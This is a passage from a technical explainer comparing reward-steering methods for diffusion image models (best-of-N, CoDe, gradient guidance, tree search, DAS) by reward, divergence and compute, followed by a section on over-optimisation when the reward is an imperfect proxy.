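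Unlike path KL, Wasserstein distance can be used with deterministic samplers. If the base and guided samplers are run from the same starting noise, their outputs can be paired, and the average squared distance between paired outputs is an upper bound on $W_2^2$. This bound may be far too high, because another pairing might give a smaller average. If guidance only swapped which starting noises led to left-facing and right-facing cats, the two distributions would be identical, but the paired outputs would be far apart.

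## Which method gives more reward for the same divergence in experiments, and at what cost?

In most published experiments, best-of-N gains modest reward and stays close to the base model. Methods that select during denoising gain more reward and diverge more, and strong gradient guidance diverges the most. Weak gradient guidance sometimes does as well as best-of-N and takes less time. Much of this evidence comes from the CoDe experiments, where Singh and colleagues compared best-of-N with two methods that select during denoising and four that use gradients.

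### A toy problem with a distant reward

The base model in Singh and colleagues' toy problem is a small diffusion model trained on the mixture of three overlapping Gaussian clusters described earlier. The reward is highest at (14, 3), where the base model rarely generates samples. If the clusters are equally likely, only about one base sample in 4,800 lands within 2 units of that point. The researchers ran best-of-N with $N$ from 2 to 500, CoDe and SVDD-PM with $N$ from 2 to 40, and DPS and Universal Guidance with guidance scales from 1 to 50. They plotted win rate against estimated KL divergence.

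Best-of-N had the best reward-divergence curve, and CoDe matched it with far fewer candidates, using $N$ from 2 to 10 where best-of-N used 30 to 500. Both methods take $N$ times the base model's denoising steps, so CoDe's smaller $N$ reduces model calls, by a factor of 10 to 15 according to Singh and colleagues.

Win rate is not a sensitive measure in this range. By the formulas for best-of-N, going from 30 candidates to 500 raises the win rate only from 96.8% to 99.8%, while the divergence rises from 2.4 to 5.2 nats. A second version of the test moved the reward's peak to the centre of the cluster at (5, 3) and also measured average reward. Best-of-N again had the best win-rate curve, but CoDe was slightly ahead on average reward. In theory, best-of-N is close to optimal for win rate whatever the reward, but not necessarily for average reward.

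DPS and Universal Guidance diverged more than best-of-N for the same win rate. As the guidance scale rose, their samples clustered around the reward's peak. SVDD-PM, which selects a sample after every denoising step, had high reward and high divergence even at $N=2$.

### Moving the reward farther away

Singh and colleagues then moved the reward's peak away from the base distribution in stages, with $N$ fixed at 10 or 50. Best-of-N's average reward dropped sharply at both values of $N$. CoDe's also dropped sharply with blocks of 320 steps, but much less with blocks of 80. SVDD-PM kept a high reward at every distance.

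The limits on each method's divergence explain this order. Shifting a Gaussian by four standard deviations takes 8 nats of divergence, and shifting it by six takes 18. With 50 candidates, best-of-N can diverge from the base model by at most 2.9 nats. In this 1,000-step sampler, the limit for CoDe is about 12 nats with blocks of 320 steps and 38 nats with blocks of 80.

SVDD-PM kept its reward by producing nearly identical samples. Their variance fell to about $10^{-4}$, compared with 4 within each cluster of the base distribution. If the reward is the logarithm of a Gaussian density with standard deviation 2 around the peak, tilting reduces a cluster's variance to $4/(1+\lambda)$, so a variance of $10^{-4}$ corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 40,000. Steering this strongly gains little reward for the added divergence. For samples centred on the peak, reducing the variance from 0.04 to 0.0001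 adds about 6 nats of divergence but raises the average reward by only 0.01.

A variant of CoDe also kept its reward as the peak moved away, even with blocks of 320 steps. But it started from a partly noised sample of the reward distribution, which already indicated roughly where the high rewards were. Someone generating images can do the same only with a reference picture that already has the desired property.

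### Aesthetic scores and file size

For images, Singh and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 denoising steps. One reward was the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small network trained on 176,000 human ratings of how attractive an image is. The prompts named animals. All values in the table are relative to the base model, which scores 1.

| Method | Reward | FID | CMMD | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
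| Best-of-N | 1.10 | 1.98 | 6.41 | 0.99 |
| CoDe | 1.27 | 2.59 | 6.60 | 0.99 |
| MPGD | 1.22 | 6.55 | 57.63 | 0.93 |
| FreeDoM | 1.29 | 4.07 | 22.45 | 0.95 |
| Universal Guidance | 1.30 | 7.53 | 65.05 | 0.86 |

CoDe's reward gain is 2.7 times that of best-of-N at almost the same CMMD, although its FID is higher. FreeDoM and Universal Guidance gain slightly more reward than CoDe but have much higher FID and CMMD. Universal Guidance also has the lowest CLIPScore, so its images match their prompts least closely.

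Best-of-N and gradient guidance never reach the same reward in the table, so it doesn't show that best-of-N is less efficient. It does suggest that best-of-N could not reach the other methods' rewards in practice. If best-of-N used 100 candidates, as in the other image tasks, and the reward is roughly normal, its gain of 0.10 would equal 2.5 standard deviations. CoDe's gain of 0.27 would equal 6.8 standard deviations, and best-of-N would need around a hundred billion draws to match it.

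JPEG file size gives a similar ordering among the selection methods. Gradient guidance doesn't apply here, because ordinary JPEG software provides no usable gradient.

| Method | $N$ | Reward | FID | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 100 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.70 |
| CoDe, blocks of 5 steps | 20 | 1.54 | 2.01 | 12.83 |
| CoDe, blocks of 5 steps | 40 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 32.70 |
| SVDD-PM | 40 | 1.83 | 2.86 | 61.75 |

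Increasing the reward also increases divergence, by more for each additional unit of reward. Doubling CoDe's candidates from 20 to 40 adds 0.11 to the reward but multiplies divergence, measured by CMMD, by 2.5. The reward also depends on when selection happens. With 40 candidates, selecting every five steps in the first half of denoising and after every step in the second half gave a reward of 1.76, while the opposite schedule gave 1.69. This reward was based on file size, which depends heavily on fine texture. The later steps determine that texture, so a reward for layout might favour early selection instead.

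Singh and colleagues also claim that CoDe achieves a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than best-of-N in the version of this task that starts from a reference picture. The upper bound on KL described earlier ends at 3.6 nats for best-of-N, with 100 candidates, and starts at 112 nats for CoDe, with 10. If their horizontal axis shows these bounds, the two curves have no KL values in common, so the plot can't show which method gains more reward at the same divergence.

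### Where mild guidance does as well as best-of-N

Three more tasks reward similarity to the style, the person's face, or the layout of rough coloured strokes in a reference picture. The results below are for methods that start from pure noise, so the reference affects only the reward. The selection methods used 100 candidates. Each cell gives reward, FID and CMMD relative to the base model.

| Method | Style | Face | Strokes |
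|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1.14 / 1.30 / 2.25 | 1.08 / 1.22 / 2.52 | 1.25 / 1.05 / 4.5 |
| DPS | 1.22 / 1.29 / 5.46 | 1.04 / 1.09 / 1.36 | 1.34 / 1.04 / 14.0 |
| CoDe | 1.34 / 1.49 / 7.40 | 1.30 / 1.25 / 6.76 | 1.41 / 0.78 / 6.5 |
| SVDD-PM | 1.44 / 1.81 / 10.93 | 1.42 / 1.42 / 9.67 | 1.56 / 1.04 / 12.0 |
| Universal Guidance | 1.39 / 4.27 / 91.13 | 1.66 / 1.69 / 29.76 | 1.55 / 2.78 / 78.0 |

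On style and strokes, DPS has more reward than best-of-N at the same FID, but by CMMD it is two to three times as far from the base model as best-of-N. On faces, DPS has less reward and less divergence, so the two methods may be at different points on similar curves of reward against divergence. These results don't show whether mild guidance or best-of-N gains more reward for the same divergence, but they contradict any general claim that guidance with gradients gains less.

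Universal Guidance uses stronger guidance and up to 72 gradient evaluations per denoising step. It has the highest reward on faces, but its CMMD is about four times CoDe's. On style, CoDe and SVDD-PM come close to or exceed its reward with a small fraction of its CMMD.

Singh and colleagues checked the results with a measure of texture similarity that none of the methods optimised. On style images, it correlated with the reward at 0.87. Universal Guidance scored 2.9 times as high as the base model for style, CoDe 1.6 times, DPS 1.2 times and best-of-N 1.1 times. On faces, CoDe scored 0.91 times as high as the base model and SVDD-PM 0.74 times, although both had raised the reward. Texture may be a poor test of whether a face looks like a particular person, so the lower scores are weak evidence that the reward gains were false.

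Starting from a partly noised reference picture raised most rewards further, but that picture caused most of the divergence. SDEdit, which uses such a start without any steering, had a style reward of 1.22, the same as DPS from pure noise, and a CMMD of 67.75. Adding CoDe's selection to the same start raised the reward to 1.52 and the CMMD to 84.45.

### Model steps, reward calls and seconds

The next table lists the compute needed for one returned image, averaged over the style, face and stroke tasks on an A100 GPU. Universal Guidance takes $m$ gradient steps and repeats each denoising step $K$ times.

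| Method | Model steps | Reward calls | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | $T$ | 0 | 14 |
| DPS | $T$ | $T$ | 82 |
| Best-of-N | $NT$ | $N$ | 267 |
| CoDe | $NT$ | $NT/B$ | 489 |
| Universal Guidance | $mKT$ | $mKT$ | 1,241 |
| SVDD-PM | $NT$ | $NT$ | 1,399 |

Singh and colleagues remark that CoDe is faster than best-of-N, but in their own timings it took 1.8 times as long. Even the version that skips some steps by starting from a partly noised reference took 336 seconds.

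The extra time goes into scoring unfinished images. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed representation, so the sampler must decode each candidate into pixels before the reward model can score it. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* reports that, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward, decoding and scoring one candidate took 58 milliseconds, while a denoising step took 15. At those speeds, CoDe, which scores every fifth step, would take about 1.8 times as long as best-of-N with the same $N$, and SVDD-PM, which scores every step, would take about 4.9 times as long. The timings of Singh and colleagues give ratios of 1.8 and 5.2, so they almost certainly used the same $N$ for all three methods.

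Best-of-N takes less time than CoDe at equal $N$, but CoDe can reach the same reward faster because it needs fewer candidates. In the file-size test, CoDe gained more reward with 40 candidates than best-of-N did with 100, and it was still well ahead with 20. If time is proportional to $N$, CoDe took about 73% of best-of-N's time with 40 candidates and about 37% with 20. It diverged further from the base model in both cases.

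Giving both methods equal time would also widen DPS's lead over best-of-N on style and strokes, where DPS took less than a quarter of the time. If the timings used 100 candidates and the rewards are roughly normal, best-of-N could draw only about 23 candidates in the time DPS took on these tasks. Its reward gain would fall from 0.14 to 0.11 on style and from 0.25 to 0.19 on strokes, compared with 0.22 and 0.34 for DPS. On faces, where DPS took twice as long, best-of-N would still be ahead, with a gain of 0.07 compared with 0.04. If the timings used fewer than 100 candidates, best-of-N would do worse in all three comparisons.

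SVDD-PM gained more reward than CoDe for the same computation in a style test where both started from a reference picture, but its higher FID indicates that it also diverged more. Ranking methods by reward per second therefore favours those that diverge most, unless they are compared at the same divergence.

### Best-of-N Guidance with two to four images

Few users will generate 100 images to keep one. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* tests budgets of two, three and four images. It compares Best-of-N Guidance with plain best-of-N and with Feynman–Kac steering, the version of sequential Monte Carlo that leaves the denoising steps unchanged. The reward is ImageReward, and the benchmark is GenEval, which has 553 prompts such as "a photo of a cow left of a stop sign". An object detector checks whether each image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour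 and position.

Each method generates four images, and the table gives the ImageReward and GenEval scores of the selected one. SDXL is a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Model and sampler | Best-of-N | Feynman–Kac steering | Best-of-N Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 50 deterministic steps | 0.682 / 0.520 | 0.636 / 0.509 | 0.793 / 0.535 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 100 random steps | 0.742 / 0.525 | 0.826 / 0.529 | 0.894 / 0.555 |
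| SDXL, 50 deterministic steps | 1.140 / 0.613 | 1.093 / 0.612 | 1.149 / 0.606 |
| SDXL, 100 random steps | 1.228 / 0.634 | 1.264 / 0.631 | 1.259 / 0.648 |

Across three budgets, and with CLIPScore as a third measure, Best-of-N Guidance came first in 29 of 36 comparisons, counting three ties. It came first in 11 of 12 comparisons on ImageReward, the reward it was optimising, but in only 6 of 12 on GenEval, including one of six with SDXL. With a budget of two images, Feynman–Kac steering had exactly the same scores as best-of-N, so in a third of the comparisons there was only one distinct alternative to Best-of-N Guidance.

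Feynman–Kac steering did worse than best-of-N with the deterministic sampler, under which copied particles finish as the same picture.

Best-of-N Guidance gains only slightly more reward than best-of-N on SDXL, which is a larger model than Stable Diffusion 1.5. It leads by 0.152 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with random steps and by 0.031 on SDXL. Under ImageReward's training loss, these leads correspond to a 54% and a 51% chance that a person prefers the image from Best-of-N Guidance. On FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model from 2024, it led by 0.038 with three images, in a test that used a single random seed.

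Guidance adds 14% to the running time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a fair comparison gives best-of-N slightly more candidates. Best-of-N's scores at two, three and four images closely follow the expected maximum of normal draws with a standard deviation of 0.72, which would give 0.84 for five images and 0.91 for six. Best-of-N Guidance scores 0.894 with four images, so it nearly matches best-of-N with six and takes about a quarter less time. On SDXL, the same reasoning puts four guided images below five unguided ones. If guidance also adds around 14% there, it has little or no advantage at equal time.

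The result also depends on the reward. When ImageReward was replaced by HPSv2, another network that predicts human preference, the best of four images scored 0.288 with guidance and 0.287 without. With HPSv2's successor, HPSv3, the scores were 7.306 and 7.287, while Feynman–Kac steering scored 7.418.

LiDAR, which steers with a separate pool of quickly generated lookahead samples, gains less reward for its computation when the user wants one image. With 50 lookahead samples and two final images, it reached an ImageReward of 0.734 in 10.6 seconds, while plain best-of-N reached 0.742 with four images in 7.1 seconds. With nine lookahead samples and four final images, LiDAR reached 0.866 in 8.2 seconds, but Best-of-N Guidance reached 0.894 in about the same time.

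### When the user wants several images

A user who wants four good pictures from the same prompt needs a high average reward and some variety. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* also tests this case on Stable Diffusion 1.5. DATE in the table is a gradient method that adjusts the numerical encoding of the prompt during denoising. Variety is the average distance between the CLIP features of two images.

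| Method | Average ImageReward | GenEval | Variety | Seconds for four images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.001 | 0.426 | 0.313 | 7.1 |
| Universal Guidance | 0.271 | 0.364 | 0.461 | 57.9 |
| DATE | 0.382 | 0.450 | 0.327 | 32.7 |
| LiDAR | 0.394 | 0.473 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| Best-of-N Guidance | 0.506 | 0.511 | 0.224 | 8.1 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 0.641 | 0.517 | 0.155 | 8.2 |

Among the gradient-free methods, more reward comes with less variety. In Best-of-N Guidance, the number of guided steps controls this tradeoff. With 25 guided steps at a guidance scale of 1, the method matches the average reward of Feynman–Kac steering (0.641) and keeps slightly more variety (0.176 compared with 0.155). With 10 guided steps, it gains 0.25 in reward without measurable loss of variety.

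At a reward of about 0.38, DATE has a variety of 0.327, compared with roughly 0.28 for Best-of-N Guidance, interpolating between tested guidance scales. But DATE takes four times as long to run and needs nearly three times the memory, because backpropagation has to store intermediate results from the network. Universal Guidance has the most variety, partly because many of its images no longer show what the prompt asked for, and its GenEval score is below the base model's.

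Plain selection can also return four images by generating more and keeping the best. The paper tests this only with a pool of five, which gave an average reward of 0.180 in 8.8 seconds. A fair comparison with the slower methods would use larger pools that take the same time. The base model can generate 32 images in the time Universal Guidance takes for four. If rewards for one prompt are roughly normal, the best four of those 32 would average about 1.0, almost four times the reward of Universal Guidance. The best four of 18 images, which take as long as DATE, would average about 0.8. The best four of seven, which take as long as LiDAR, would average about 0.4, about the same as LiDAR. Only the two fastest methods in the table would still earn more reward than plain selection.

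With this kind of selection, picking one of the four kept images at random makes any output at most $n/4$ times as probable as under the base model, where $n$ is the size of the pool. The KL divergence is therefore at most $\log(n/4)$, or 2.1 nats for a pool of 32. None of the steered methods in the table has a measured divergence, so we can't place them on a reward-against-KL curve.

Best-of-N Guidance gains more reward with a larger population. At 32 images, it reached an average reward of 0.854 in 56 seconds, while LiDAR with 100 lookahead samples reached 0.405 in 61 seconds. A leader chosen from 32 particles is usually better than one chosen from four, but LiDAR's lookahead pool does not improve as the number of final images grows.

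Unlike plain best-of-N, Best-of-N Guidance also has settings that must be tuned to the model, such as which denoising steps to guide. With four guided steps placed about 40% of the way through denoising, the selected image's GenEval score rose from 0.532 to 0.559. Placing them 20%, 60% or 80% of the way through left the GenEval score slightly below that of plain best-of-N, though ImageReward rose in every case.

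### Tree search and closeness to the tilted distribution

Diffusion Tree Search uses the results of earlier runs to decide where to start new ones. Jain and colleagues report that on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it matched the highest reward found by best-of-N with up to five times fewer calls to the diffusion model. They measured reward with ImageReward on the 200 prompts of DrawBench, a benchmark of difficult image descriptions, and with the aesthetic predictor on 45 animal prompts.

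Because best-of-N's reward grows slowly with $N$, a fivefold reduction in model calls corresponds to a moderate gain in reward. If rewards are normally distributed, going from 20 candidates to 100 raises the expected maximum by 0.64 standard deviations. The number of model calls also doesn't reflect the waiting time in a partly sequential search, which Jain and colleagues reduce by processing nodes in batches.

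Jain and colleagues tested Diffusion Tree Sampling, the sampling version of the method, against a known tilted distribution, which is rare. The base model generates images of every class, and the reward is the log-probability that a classifier assigns to one class. With $\lambda=1$ and an accurate classifier, the tilted distribution is the distribution of images in that class, so real images of the class can serve as the reference. The datasets included MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits. Each method was allowed a million model calls, and its samples were compared with the real images by FID.

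| Method | One digit (MNIST) | Odd or even digits (MNIST) | One class (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 0.359 | 0.123 | 0.486 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.313 |
| DAS | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.241 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.195 |

Of these four methods, DPS was farthest from the correct distribution in all three tests, and it often produced images unlike any the base model would generate. Yet on CIFAR-10 it had the highest average reward, −0.002, compared with −0.305 for Diffusion Tree Sampling. A reward that close to zero means the classifier was almost certain about nearly every image. The classifier is only about 85% accurate, so real images would not all receive such confident scores. The DPS samples had therefore overshot the tilted distribution, as guided samples do in the Gaussian example.

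### Conditions that favour each method

A small batch of base-model images can show whether best-of-N is practical for a new reward. The batch gives an estimate of the reward's standard deviation for one prompt, and the number of draws needed depends on the desired gain divided by that standard deviation. For a normally distributed reward, best-of-N needs about 27 draws to gain two standard deviations on average, 440 to gain three and 19,000 to gain four. With ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the standard deviation is about 0.72, gaining one point takes seven or eight draws and gaining two takes more than 200. These figures can be far off if the reward has heavy tails or depends on a feature that no image in the batch has.

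When best-of-N needs too many draws, the choice depends on whether the reward has a gradient. If it has none, CoDe can reach higher rewards, using smaller blocks for rewards farther from the base distribution. CoDe is less suitable when the reward depends on details missing from the blurred denoised estimates.

If the reward's gradient is available, mild guidance such as DPS is a reasonable choice for producing many images with a moderate gain in each. In the timings above, it takes about six times as long per image as the base model, so it has to gain more reward than best-of-6 to justify the time. Best-of-6 gains 1.27 standard deviations for a normally distributed reward, at a divergence of 0.96 nats. The evidence for strong guidance is much weaker. In the CoDe experiments, Universal Guidance took 4.7 times as long as best-of-N and had no clear advantage over selection during denoising,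 except on faces.

Which method ranks higher can depend on how many images the user needs. Best-of-N keeps only one of its candidates, so ten independent outputs require ten separate searches, whereas guidance returns every image it generates. Feynman–Kac steering works well for a single image but tends to return near-copies when the user wants several. A user who can accept the best few images from one shared pool of base samples avoids both the repeated searches and the near-copies, provided a pool of that size contains images with high enough reward.

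## What happens when the reward is an imperfect measure of what is wanted?

Steering toward an imperfect reward usually improves the outputs at first, but steering too far makes them worse. Exact guidance does not prevent this, because the tilted distribution is optimal only for the reward used to define it. Best-of-N can be safer than exact guidance at the same KL divergence, but it also over-optimises once $N$ is large enough.

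### A bad sampler and a bad reward

Let $r(x)$ be the measured reward and $g(x)$ the true reward, the quality that the user wants but cannot compute. Exact tilting and best-of-N both multiply an output's probability by a factor that depends only on its score $r(x)$, so outputs with the same score keep the proportions they had in the base model. If $G(s)$ is the average true reward of base-model outputs that score $s$, then the average true reward under either method is the average of $G$ over the scores that method produces.

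This distinguishes errors in the reward from errors in the sampler. If $G$ falls at high scores, the reward is wrong there, and even a perfect sampler makes its outputs worse by reaching those scores. If steered outputs are worse than base outputs with the same score, the error is in the sampler. The plug-in estimates used in most reward guidance can cause sampler errors even when the reward is right.

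For exact tilting, differentiating the average true reward gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{q_\lambda}(g, r).$$

More tilting toward high reward improves average quality as long as the higher-scoring outputs in the current tilted distribution also tend to be better. The covariance between reward and quality can be positive in the base model and turn negative as the tilt increases.

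Suppose that $x$ is the blueness of a picture, with base distribution $N(0,1)$, and that the measured reward is $x$. The user wants some blue but not too much, so the true reward is $g = x - x^2/4$. Tilting by $\lambda$ shifts the mean of $x$ to $\lambda$ and raises the average true reward by $\lambda - \lambda^2/4$. This gain peaks at 1 when $\lambda=2$, at a divergence of 2 nats. At $\lambda=4$, or 8 nats, the gain is back to zero, although the average measured reward has doubled from 2 to 4.

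### The rise and fall in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern on language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true, or "gold", reward in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised each smaller model's score with best-of-N or with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights.

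With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The best-of-N formula has the same shape as the blueness example, where $\alpha=\sqrt2$ and $\beta=1/2$. It peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and declines more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to $N=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and then confirmed its prediction up to $N=60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

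The exact shape is less certain for other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as that formula. Neither formula comes from reward guidance, and the image experiments described below can't be used to test either formula because they don't report KL divergence.

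Random error in the reward model isn't enough to explain the fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues show that if the measured reward is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, the true reward always rises with the measured one, only more slowly. If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, the true reward rises by half a unit for each unit of measured reward. The true reward can fall only if the errors have heavier tails than Gaussian noise or depend on the output, as when a reward for blue ignores whether the picture is already too blue.

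Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise it, so they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. When the gold reward was plotted against the measured reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the measured reward at a given divergence but didn't detectably raise the gold reward. The penalty worked like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A better curve of measured reward against KL is therefore weak evidence of better outputs.

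### How far a reward model can take the sampler

A reward model trained on more comparisons can support more steering. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simple case. Each possible response has an independent Gaussian quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of the responses suits any given prompt. After $M$ comparisons, no method with a divergence of at most $K$ nats can gain more than

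$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first term is the square-root limit from earlier. The second is there because comparisons carry no information about responses that never appeared in them. With ImageReward's roughly 137,000 comparisons and $p=0.001$, divergence beyond about 5.6 nats would bring no further gain. The figure is only illustrative, because a real reward model generalises from one picture to similar ones. The bound also doesn't explain why the gain might fall, only why it might level off.

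In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the researchers trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000. They tried best-of-N up to $N=8{,}192$ and took the highest gold reward for each model. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, this peak grew almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2=0.992$), but $\log M$ fitted nearly as well (0.990) and $\sqrt M$ much worse (0.803). The returns to more data clearly diminish, but the exact formula is less certain.

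### Blue pictures without the artist

Dandapanthula and Boffi show that strong guidance can remove subjects and colors from FLUX.1 images. One reward was the average of the blue channel minus the averages of the red and green channels. Guidance toward it produced flat blue pictures missing the artist or the candles named in the prompt, and it washed the orange out of a fox's fur in another picture. A second reward was the brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the brightness outside it. Guidance raised this reward by removing a welder from the scene.

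ImageReward failed in less obvious ways:

- An archaeologist who should have been brushing paper talismans had no brush, and the scene looked unnatural.
- A market scene got brighter lamps, but the rest stayed washed out. The generation prompt asked for dull colours, while ImageReward scored the result against a prompt for a vibrant market.
- A prompt for a miner in a split scene, above and below ground, gave one dramatic scene without the split.

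Reward damping weakens guidance early in denoising. With it, the artist, the candles, the fox's orange fur, the welder and the split scene all remained. The archaeologist had a brush, and the market improved more evenly.

Blueness omits most of what makes a picture good, but Dandapanthula and Boffi attribute these failures to the plug-in approximation, which is plausible. Among images of a given blueness, an exact sampler would omit the artist only as often as the base model does. The damped pictures were still very blue, which suggests that the reward could rise without losing the subject. But a few example pictures can't establish how often this happens, and damping also reduces the total guidance. A stronger test would compare many damped and undamped images with the same reward.

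Selection without gradients can have the same problem. One of the rewards that Singh and colleagues tested was small file size, which doesn't measure whether the image matches the prompt. SVDD-PM selects after every denoising step, so it can favour emptier images hundreds of times.

### Rewards that DAS was not optimising

A held-out reward, one that the sampler doesn't optimise, can reveal some of these failures. Kim and colleagues used DAS, their combination of guidance and sequential Monte Carlo, to steer images toward high scores on PickScore, a network that predicts human preference. They then scored the images with two other preference networks, HPSv2 and ImageReward. The DPO version of SDXL in the table was fine-tuned on human preferences.

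| Model | PickScore (optimised) | HPSv2 (held out) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.220 | 0.284 | 0.41 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DAS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 1.06 |
| SDXL | 0.225 | 0.285 | 0.82 |
| SDXL with DPO | 0.23 | 0.29 | 1.24 |
| SDXL with DAS | 0.255 | 0.306 | 1.40 |

Both held-out scores rose along with the optimised score. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ImageReward gain of 0.65 corresponds to a predicted 66% chance that a person prefers the steered image. The variety of images hardly changed.

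Held-out scores matter most when the optimised scores are close. In another test, methods could query the LAION aesthetic predictor only 1,024 times and had to learn an approximation of it. SEIKO, which fine-tunes the diffusion model on that approximation, reached an aesthetic score of 6.88, and DAS reached 6.77. But on ImageReward, the held-out score, SEIKO averaged −0.31 and DAS averaged 1.25.

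DAS also used a learned, differentiable approximation of file size to reduce average JPEG size from 116 to 71 kilobytes, while CLIPScore stayed at 0.26. Steering toward small files can therefore preserve what the prompt asks for, at least at this strength and as measured by CLIPScore.

Kim and colleagues ran their sampler with the aesthetic score as the reward, both with and without tempering, which gradually increases the reward strength during denoising. Both versions aim at the same tilted distribution. Without tempering, ImageReward was low even with 32 particles, while four or eight particles with tempering gave high scores on both rewards. Both versions used the same aesthetic predictor, so the low ImageReward came from poor sampling rather than from the predictor.

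### Is best-of-N safer?

Best-of-N only returns images that the base model generated unaided, so it can't create a new kind of failure. It also makes no image more than $N$ times as probable as under the base model, so a flaw found in a share $\varepsilon$ of base images appears in at most a share $N\varepsilon$ of the selected ones. Exact tilting has no such limit, because a high enough score can make a flaw common however rare it was in the base model. The limit also doesn't hold for repeated selection during denoising, because each selection can multiply the probability again.

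Suppose that one in a thousand images from the base model has a flaw that makes the reward model give it a score of 6, although its true quality is −3. For all other images, the score equals the true quality and follows $N(0,1)$.

| Method | KL (nats) | Share of flawed images | Average measured reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-9 | 1.31 | 0.9% | 1.53 | 1.44 |
| Exact tilting | 1.31 | 20% | 2.03 | 0.19 |

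Exact tilting gets more measured reward than best-of-N for the same divergence, as the theory guarantees, but it does so by returning flawed images far more often. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a score of 6 counts no more than any other winning score.

This protection weakens as $N$ grows. In the same example, 10% of the selected images are flawed at $N=100$, and the average true quality is 1.98. At $N=1{,}000$, 63% are flawed and the average true quality is −0.71, below that of the base model.

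Best-of-N also does better than exact tilting in the blueness example, where the error is gradual. The table gives the gain in true reward over the base model.

| $N$ | KL (nats) | Best-of-N | Exact tilting at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

At equal KL, best-of-N gives a narrower distribution of scores than exact tilting, so it produces fewer pictures that are far too blue. Exact tilting would be slightly better if the reward were accurate, so the advantage of best-of-N depends on what kind of errors the reward makes.

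Over-optimisation can begin at a small $N$, even though the divergence from the base model is still small. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about as much disagreement as in real annotations. Best-of-N got worse beyond $N=16$, where its KL divergence is only 1.8 nats.

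The method with less divergence doesn't always give better images, either. Kim and colleagues compared DAS with best-of-N using 1 to 128 particles or samples. They optimised PickScore and held out HPSv2 for evaluation. DAS scored higher on both at equal computation, while best-of-N improved little beyond a certain point. Even at 128 samples, best-of-N diverges from the base model by at most 3.9 nats, so it may not have moved far enough to match DAS's gains. The experiment didn't measure the divergence of DAS, so it can't show which method is safer at equal KL.

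### Softer selection and other remedies

Soft best-of-N picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked, so the result depends less on a single overestimated score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses both soft and standard best-of-N when the measured reward is wrong, and Geuter and colleagues cite it as showing that the soft version can reduce reward over-optimisation.

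*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robot-control models that turn camera images and instructions into actions. As $N$ grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. At $N=75$, soft selection with a moderate $\lambda$ modestly improved the observed outcomes, but no single $\lambda$ was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

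Soft selection may also be no better than a smaller $N$. In the blueness example, it approaches exact tilting when $N$ is large, so its best possible gain is about 1.0. That is more than the 0.83 from plain best-of-1,000 but less than the 1.19 from plain best-of-30. Soft selection also offers little protection against a rare flaw with a very high score, because a candidate with that flaw still gets most of the selection probability whenever it appears.

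Other remedies change the scores or limit the selection:

- **Ensembles** combine several reward models. They reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), because the models can share errors. That paper instead proposes pessimism, which lowers scores that are likely to be unreliable, and works with a single existing reward model.
- **Regularised best-of-N** adds a penalty for leaving the base distribution. The version with a KL penalty needs output probabilities, which are hard to compute for images. A version based on Wasserstein distance between embeddings would be easier to adapt.
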